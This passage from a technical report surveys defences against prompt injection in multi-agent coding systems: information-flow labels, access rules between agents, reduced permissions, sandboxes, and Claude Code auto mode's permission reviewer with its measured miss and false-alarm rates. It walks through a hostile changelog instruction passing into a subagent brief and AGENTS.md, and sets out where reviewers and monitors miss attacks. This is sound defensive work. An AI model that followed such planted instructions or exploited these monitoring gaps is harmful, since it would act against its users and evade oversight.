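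The attack results are only weak evidence for the split brief, and the proof supports it more strongly. With CaMeL in each agent, only about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded, so multi-CaMeL had few left to stop, though all of them had crossed between agents in a brief. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no defence, probably more because the benchmark's attacks are fixed than because the model is robust. Most of the loss in task success comes from CaMeL itself, and splitting the brief adds little.

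Many tasks failed because the plan was already fixed when a tool's result showed that another step was needed. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a different one, and the parent's program continued because its planner never saw the answer. Hiding text from the planner protects it from hostile instructions but also prevents it from noticing accidental mistakes.

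The guarantee has limits too. Untrusted data can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter can also miss an indirect influence. Suppose a program marks an update as safe and changes that mark only if the changelog mentions a problem. If the changelog mentions none, the mark may keep its trusted label even though it depends on the changelog. Finally, multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each has one parent, but not agents that communicate through a shared folder or message queue, as they do in many coding workflows.

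### Hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), hides less from its planner. It uses information-flow control, which means tracking labels on data through a program and checking them wherever the data could do harm. The labels cover integrity (whether to trust the data) and confidentiality (who may see it).

When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's integrity label with that of the planner's context. If the data is less trusted than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. Otherwise, the data goes straight into the context. The planner can therefore read trusted results and change its plan, and less trusted text doesn't lower the integrity label of everything that follows. Secret data can also enter the context, and policies then control where the agent may send it.

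This approach depends on the accuracy of the original labels. The evaluation used AgentDojo, which has no labels, so the researchers had to infer them or make assumptions about which data to trust. A team working in a code repository would have to make the same decision for every file. It could label files by their location and by who last changed them, so that a maintainer's source file is trusted and anything inside an installed package is not. But if a maintainer merges a stranger's contribution without reading it closely, the label will be wrong.

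### Rules on the path between agents

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a system based on mandatory access control, in which a program can't change the rules that govern it. SEAgent records which agents and tools have passed information to one another and checks the route before each tool call, but it doesn't hide any text.

In SEAgent, a developer first labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels cover what it acts on (local, external or physical), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trusted and whether it is private. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph of the information flows. One rule denies any moderately or highly sensitive write or execution that comes after unfiltered external data on the same route, however many agents are in between. The graph is separate from the messages, so the route stays recorded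 even when one agent passes another only a plain-text brief.

Attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark. Its checks took about 6 milliseconds or less on average.

It is harder to judge how much SEAgent reduces an agent's usefulness, because Ji and colleagues measured that on other benchmarks. On API-Bank, a set of tasks for a single agent, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. In a version of the test that also used its memory system, SEAgent's accuracy on tasks needing two tools was 50.0%, against 74.4% for an unprotected agent. It did better than the unprotected agent on tasks needing one tool (77.8% against 75.8%) and on those needing three or more (77.8% against 66.7%). Ji and colleagues switched the rules off in the test with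 several agents. The evidence that SEAgent protects one agent from another is a worked example, in which a browser agent asks a smart-lock agent to open a door. The example doesn't show how much the rules would hinder a team of agents doing real work.

Coding agents would need more precise labels than these tests used. A file-reading tool has one fixed set of labels, but it reads both the team's own code and strangers' changelogs. If the developer labels the tool as local, the rule for external data won't apply to the changelogs. If the developer labels it as external and unfiltered, the agent can't edit anything after reading its first file. SEAgent's rules can also match a tool's arguments, so a developer could write a separate rule for files inside installed packages. But developers would have to anticipate each case, because SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers.

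SEAgent's memory system is an alternative to compaction. It clears the agents' contexts after each user request and keeps the original messages and tool results, each tagged with its source. For the next request, a model selects the entries it needs but is not allowed to rewrite them, and SEAgent restores their routes in the graph. This avoids summaries that attribute a stranger's words to the user, an error that a provenance check can only partly repair.

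### Limiting which agent may call which

ControlValve, a design from October 2025, restricts the calls between agents. It creates a graph of permitted calls in advance and blocks any call outside it. A model also generates specific rules for each permitted call.

Such a graph is suited to stopping attacks that bring in an agent the task doesn't need. In the false-error attacks by Triedman and colleagues, the user only asked the system to open a file or web page, so a graph for that task could have left out the agent that ran the code.

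The graph would help less in the changelog example, because the orchestrator is supposed to call the subagent that updates the library, and the hostile line is in the brief for that call. Only the rules attached to the call could catch it. It is also hard to draw a narrow graph for coding, since most tasks legitimately need an agent that can run code.

### Cutting a subagent's permissions

Permissions limit the damage even if every label is wrong. A subagent should have no more than its parent, no more than its task needs, and no more than is safe given what it will read. If *a* is the parent and *b* the subagent, the rule is

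permissions(b) = permissions(a) ∩ needed(b) ∩ safe(b)

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must be in all three sets. One set comes from DelegateGuard's comparison with the parent, and another comes from the role-based limit of Cai and colleagues. The third, safe(b), depends on the trust label of the text the subagent reads. For the subagent that updates the library, the result might be as follows.

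| Permission | Parent has it | Task needs it | Safe with strangers' text | Subagent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit a copy of the project | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run tests in a sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch any web page | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the issue tracker | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publish a release | Yes | No | No | No |

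The subagent loses web access because it can read private code, and a web request could carry that code to an attacker. If the subagent needs the library's online documentation, another subagent with no access to the project can fetch it.

The harness has to make these cuts before the subagent reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026) proves a version of this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* for agents that fix their plan in advance. Suppose a monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores any of them. Then the injection can't reveal anything to an attacker that the same agent wouldn't reveal if its model ignored all untrusted instructions. If the monitor withdraws a tool later than that, the injection can use it in the meantime.

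The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. It covers leaks but not damage such as deleted files, and it leaves out multi-agent systems. It also doesn't measure usefulness, since a monitor that blocks every call would pass. For example, a task that requires sending a reply after reading an email can't be completed once the sending tool is gone.

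Another option is to ask the user, but the wording of the approval matters. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves sending a reply, and the approval covers the next message, whatever it contains. An injection uses that approval to send private data, and the monitor then blocks the user's own reply. If the user approves the exact text instead, the injection can send only that text. An attacker who can time the messages might still learn whether the private data matches the reply, but this leaks much less.

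The orchestrator needs the same restrictions as its subagents. When it reads a report based on the changelog, it indirectly reads a stranger's text, so the minimum rule makes its later output untrusted. If it also holds the publishing credentials, restricting the subagent achieves little. The publishing step should run in a new context that receives the user's request and the version number accepted by the fixed rule, but not the report.

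### Sandboxes and protected files

A subagent that can edit code and run tests can run any program it writes, so a short list of tools may give a false sense of security. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* notes that a harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what the resulting program does. The operating system can, because its restrictions apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

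NVIDIA considers three restrictions mandatory:

- **Network access:** programs in the sandbox can connect only to approved addresses. This should include the lookup of website names, which can itself carry data out.
- **Files outside the workspace:** the agent can't write to them. Some files in a home folder run automatically when the user opens a terminal, and others decide where programs send data.
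- **Agent configuration:** the agent can't change instruction files, hooks, skills or tool-server settings, even inside the workspace. The user has to edit them by hand, and the harness should not offer an approval button.

NVIDIA also recommends a fresh approval for each exception, because a permission that is granted once and then reused is too broad. But users who see many prompts start approving them without reading. As a compromise, NVIDIA suggests letting the agent work freely inside the workspace, except on configuration files, and blocking access to the most sensitive files even if the user approves it. Everything else needs a specific exception or the user's approval.

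Write protection would have stopped the orchestrator in the library example from saving its notes in AGENTS.md. But many developers want agents to record what they learn about a project, and write protection gets in the way of that. The agent could instead write its notes to an ordinary file and let the user move the useful ones into AGENTS.md. The protected list has to include the settings of every agent used on the project and files that don't exist yet. Even then, it will miss ordinary project files that a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs.

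In automated workflows, giving each job a separate workspace prevents one job from affecting another through shared files. OpenAI did this when it split its issue workflow into isolated jobs. In the library example, one job could read the changelog and prepare the update without credentials. It would output only proposed changes, and a fixed check would reject any that touched a configuration file. A second job, with publishing rights, would start from a clean copy of the project and apply the changes after a person had approved them. The second job should not run the new code, because the code would then have access to the credentials.

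### Coding tasks need free text

Most of the published results above come from office, banking, travel and maintenance tasks, where an agent can often reduce a document to a name, a date or an amount. A programmer has to read explanations, examples and error messages, and often can't plan the next step before reading them.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this case but don't test it. They compare three designs for a coding agent. The first asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, which is tiring, and a deceived agent can get around it. For example, instead of installing a hostile package, the agent can add it to the code and leave the user to install it. The second restricts the agent to trusted documentation, which is safer but makes the agent much less useful. In the third and safest design, a quarantined model turns outside documentation into a strict description of the available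 functions, for instance with method names limited to 30 characters. The coding agent then sees no explanations or examples.

A less restrictive option is to let one agent read free text and write code in a sandbox with no credentials or open network access. By the minimum rule, the code it writes is untrusted too. That label doesn't interfere with work in the sandbox, but the code becomes dangerous when a developer runs it or a release job publishes it. Before then, someone has to raise its label, usually by reviewing the changes. Tests help, but tests written by the same agent are also untrusted.

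This limits what hostile text can do while the agent is working, but the reviewer still has to find any flaw hidden in otherwise good code. Labels can't detect such flaws, and finding them gets harder as agents write more of the code.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Path it covers | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL in each agent | From tool output to that agent's plan | The agent can't adapt its plan to what it reads | A brief carries hostile text to the next planner |
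| Multi-CaMeL | Briefs and reports between parent and subagent | Slightly more than CaMeL alone | False values; shared files and queues |
| FIDES | From untrusted data to the planner's context | Every source needs a correct label | A wrong label lets hostile text in |
| SEAgent | Any recorded route from a source to a tool, across agents | Rules and labels written by hand | The system allows whatever no rule covers |
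| ControlValve | Calls between agents | A graph of permitted calls | Hostile text in the brief for a permitted call |
| Strictly typed returns | From a reader to the agent that acts | Explanations and examples are lost | A valid but false answer |
| Reduced permissions | Everything the subagent does | Some tasks need another agent or the user | Misuse of the permissions that remain |
| Sandbox and protected files | Every program in the sandbox, and later sessions | Less automatic setup and memory | Hostile code that someone later runs outside |

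The last two rows are the easiest place to start for a coding system already in use, because they require no labels and no change to how the agents plan. A split brief is worth adding when a subagent needs only a few values from an untrusted source. Full separation of planner and reader suits narrow, repeated jobs, such as sorting issues or updating version numbers, where a developer can write down the steps in advance.

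## Detecting escalation while agents run

Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't detect when it starts following instructions from an untrusted source. That requires monitoring the system as it runs. The harness can inspect text or actions at five points, each with its own blind spots.

| Where to look | What the evidence shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
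| Tool output on arrival | The full text and the tool that returned it | Whether the agent will act on it, or whether an ordinary-looking setup step is hostile |
| A brief before delegation | The task, next to the user's request | What the subagent will read, or what a script named in the brief does |
| A proposed action | The exact command or tool call | Why the agent chose it, or everything a program will do once it starts |
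| A report on return | The subagent's actions and its account of them | Facts in the source that the subagent left out |
| A change to standing configuration | The old text, the new text and the agent that made the change | Who first wrote the words, or what later sessions will do with them |

The brief is the best place to catch a rise in instruction level, because the harness can still identify it as written by an agent. Checking the proposed action is the last chance to prevent harm, because the subagent has already acted by the time its report comes back.

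### How auto mode watches a session

Anthropic has described in detail one system that covers most of these points. In Claude Code's auto mode, a permission reviewer decides on many actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Anthropic introduced the mode as a research preview on March 24 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August.

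Combining the design in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* with the current documentation, the library update from the earlier example would go through these checks:

1. The orchestrator opens the changelog. Before the model reads the text, a separate screen scans it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the screen finds one, the harness adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text.
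2. The orchestrator writes a brief. The reviewer evaluates it before the subagent starts and can refuse the delegation.
3. The subagent proposes actions. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project generally go to the reviewer, while reads and ordinary edits inside the project do not.
4. The subagent finishes. The reviewer checks its actions and its final report. If it flags either, the orchestrator gets the report with a security warning at the top.
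5. The orchestrator tries to change a settings file. Certain protected files and folders go to the reviewer even if a rule allows the edit.

An auditor's canary tests a check only if it triggers that check. If the marker file belongs inside the project, the subagent can create it with the file-editing tool without prior approval, and the reviewer sees the action only when it checks the subagent's finished work. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes the `.claude` folder and the tool-server settings, but not a top-level AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, so a team that uses those files should monitor changes to them separately.

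The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter that is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model checks the action again, with reasoning before the decision. In the original design, the reviewer received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It now also receives CLAUDE.md, but no longer receives read-only lookups such as file searches.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the reviewer's input so that the agent can't argue for approval, and removes tool output so that hostile text can't reach the reviewer directly. This also removes useful evidence. If an agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. When Anthropic showed the reviewer everything, the reviewer did worse on actions that exceeded the user's request. Showing it only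 tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

According to He and colleagues, Codex's reviewer also sees the agent's messages and can open files, so it can inspect a script before approving it. Claude Code's reviewer can't open a script it hasn't already seen in the session.

Anthropic argues that the screen and the reviewer reinforce each other, since an attack must get past both. That is probably true, but the benefit depends on how often they miss the same attacks. Suppose the screen misses 10% of attacks and the reviewer misses 6%. If their errors are independent, 0.6% of attacks get past both. If the screen also misses every attack that the reviewer misses, 6% still get through. An instruction that looks like a routine part of the task could mislead both.

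### Measured misses and false alarms

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error counted | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

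The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 10% to about 30%. None of the sets tests instruction privilege escalation directly, and Anthropic gives no separate rates for the screen or the handoff checks. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed change as consent to overwrite the project's history.

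People who have to approve every step catch far fewer dangerous commands than Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their usual permission prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their review to auto mode would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

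Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test the reviewer with synthetic attacks. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study still got through.

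### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In the same post, Anthropic reports a test it commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as data theft, fraud or credential phishing. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

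This is a strong result for the whole system but weak evidence that the reviewer helps, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. With permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The Codex results are better evidence of what a reviewer can add. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, so review prevented roughly two thirds of the successes.

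The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not adapted to the models under test. Attacks tuned on one Claude model might transfer better to other Claude models than to GPT, so this choice doesn't obviously favour Anthropic. But an attacker who adapted the attacks to each system might do better against all of them.

The test used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5 with a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying models more than a complete deployment, and that OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Anthropic's account doesn't mention subagents, so the lack of successful attacks is not evidence about subagent briefs or reports. The 720 attempts without a successful attack put the upper limit on the success rate near 0.5% for these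 scenarios, but the test included only 72 scenarios.

Willison asked for more independent confirmation. Independent researchers, including Johann Rehberger and He et al., have since reported successful attacks on reviewed sessions. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports Rehberger's findings. Rehberger recommends relying on operating-system isolation and network limits.

### Why a better reviewer can't repair a wrong label

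A permission reviewer has to decide whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it. It can often judge the danger from the command itself, but it has to judge consent from the conversation it receives, where it assumes that messages labeled as the user's came from the user.

He and colleagues write the decision as

d = M_r(C_r, x)

where x is the proposed action, C_r is the version of the conversation the harness prepares for the reviewer, and M_r is the reviewing model. The answer d is to allow the action, deny it or ask the user. Now compare two sessions. In one, the user approved x. In the other, an orchestrator copied the same approval from a file into a brief, and the harness delivered it as a user message. If C_r looks the same in both, the limit that Fei and colleagues proved for judging authorship from text applies, and a stricter reviewer will refuse the real user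 as often as the stranger.

Anthropic checks the brief when the orchestrator delegates a task, because the task is still recognisable then as the orchestrator's choice. If the check misses a bad brief, later reviews of the subagent's actions start from an incorrect record of what the user consented to.

A safer design would give the reviewer the original user's messages in one field and the brief, marked as written by an agent, in another. The reviewer could then use the brief to understand an action without treating the brief as permission. The harness would have to keep the two fields separate through every further delegation.

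Compaction can also remove evidence that the reviewer needs. If a user says "don't push", Claude Code's reviewer blocks pushes even when its default rules would allow them. But Anthropic warns that the reviewer rereads this limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost when compaction removes the message.

The reviewer doesn't always receive the same text as the agent. In the versions that He and colleagues examined, Claude Code's reviewer did not receive the text of scheduled tasks, and Codex removed stored goals before later reviews. Leaving this text out prevents the reviewer from treating it as consent, but also hides the reason for the agent's actions. An auditor should record the reviewer's input as well as the agent's.

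### When false alarms outnumber detections

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 actions a week to the reviewer, and ten of them result from escalation. If Anthropic's rates hold for these actions, the outcome is as follows.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught, out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
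| False alarms | about 8,500 | about 400 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.1% | 2% |

The last row comes from a general formula. If r is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f]

With r = 0.0001, m = 0.17 and f = 0.004, this gives about 0.02. At five minutes per alarm, a security team would spend 34 hours a week to find eight real cases. Real cases would outnumber false alarms only if more than about one action in 210 were dangerous.

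The same false-alarm rate causes much less trouble when a flag only blocks an action. In auto mode the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to do the job, so a false alarm tends to cause only one retry. It therefore makes sense to block every flagged action but alert a person only when other evidence supports the flag. Suppose a second check compares each flagged action with the user's original messages, catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. The 400 false alarms drop to eight, and seven or eight real cases remain. This again assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes.

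Small tests can't establish false-alarm rates this low. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, a prompt injection test for coding agents, records whether an agent resists an attack and whether it explicitly flags it. It reports no false alarms, but it has only ten harmless samples. A test would need about 920 harmless samples with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.4%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

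### What to log at each handoff

An alert is much easier to investigate if the harness has recorded how the text reached the agent. Each record needs the text's origin, its assigned level, the parent agent, the recipient's permissions, the approving party, a timestamp, and a number that later records can refer to. The log for the hostile changelog might look like this.

| Record | Origin | Assigned level | Parent agent | Recipient's permissions | Approving party |
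|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchestrator reads the changelog | Package author | Tool | None | Read, edit, run commands | Built-in rule for reads |
| 2. Orchestrator sends the brief | User's request, record 1 | User | Orchestrator | Edit project, run tests | Permission reviewer |
| 3. Subagent returns its report | Record 2, project files | Tool | Orchestrator | As in record 1 | Permission reviewer |
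| 4. Harness compacts the conversation | User's messages, records 1 to 3 | User | None | As in record 1 | None |
| 5. Orchestrator edits AGENTS.md | Record 4 | System-effective at next launch | None | Whatever later sessions have | Built-in rule for project edits |

An investigator who finds the marker file can search the stored text for its random name. The name first appears in record 1 at the tool level and then in record 2 at the user level, so the instruction gained authority in the brief. The line is also in a summary (record 4) and in AGENTS.md (record 5), where it could affect later sessions. If the brief includes a claim that the user approved the file, the investigator can see from the last column that only the reviewer did.

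The harness has to fill in the approving party from how the approval arrived, such as a click, a rule or a reviewer's verdict, and never from claims in the text. The origin field is harder to fill in, and the safe choice is to list everything in the model's context. Almost every brief will then show a rise in level, so the field is useful for investigations but too broad to trigger alerts by itself.

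Existing telemetry provides part of this. Anthropic's traces, still in beta, nest a subagent's model requests and tool calls under the parent's call, so a whole chain of delegation appears as one record. Anthropic also logs tool decisions, connections to tool servers and changes of permission mode as events. In Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, every event includes the number of the user prompt that led to it.

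These logs can be misleading about who or what approved a call. According to Anthropic, when the reviewer decides a call in Cowork, the event lists the source of the decision as "config", which could be mistaken for a fixed rule. A separate field contains the reviewer's verdict: allow, block, no usable verdict or unavailable. Cowork denies the call in the last two cases, and a sudden increase in either is worth investigating because the reviewer may have stopped working.

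Anthropic's *Monitoring* says that Claude Code exports telemetry only after someone enables it, and leaves out prompts and tool arguments by default, so some of the evidence is missing unless a team turns it on. An administrator can lock the address that receives the logs, but a developer can still switch off a type of log unless the administrator locks that setting too. Export errors are also hidden by default, so the team should send a test event and confirm that it arrives. The team should restrict access to the stored text because it may contain secrets. The text may also contain the hostile instruction, so any agent helping to investigate must treat the log as untrusted.

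### Responding to an alert

A block or a warning isn't enough to contain an attack. Claude Code's auto mode pauses and goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. The engineering post said that Claude Code would end the process if there was no user to ask, but Anthropic's current documentation says that the agent keeps working. A team that runs agents unattended therefore needs its own way to stop them.

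The team should use the parent field to find and stop every agent below the one that read the hostile text, including background sessions and scheduled tasks. If the text reached the orchestrator through a report or summary, the team should also stop the orchestrator and its other subagents. Killing a process loses any telemetry it hasn't sent, and Anthropic says Claude Code exports logs and traces every five seconds by default. If the team can first freeze the environment and cut its network access, it can save the files and recent records before ending the processes. If damage is still happening, stopping it matters more than saving the last few seconds of logs.

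Operators should replace every password, key and token that any of these agents could read, even if the log doesn't show them using it. A program started by an agent may have copied a key without leaving a separate record, and someone else could still use the copy after the agent is stopped. Operators should also cancel active login sessions, since these can stay open after a password is changed.

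Restoring the configuration means going back to a version from before the hostile text first entered the system, which may not be the latest backup. The project's inventory of standing configuration shows what else to check. In the changelog example, AGENTS.md has to be clean before anyone starts a new session, or the harness will load the instruction again at the highest level.

The origin field identifies the briefs, reports, compaction summaries and saved memories that agents derived from the hostile text. Operators should remove all of these from use and keep a copy for the investigation. They shouldn't rely on an agent to edit the hostile line out of a summary, because it may miss a rephrased version or a false claim of approval. Someone also has to review any code the agents wrote after reading the changelog. The task can then restart in a new session from the messages the user typed,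 with the changelog left out until someone has checked it.
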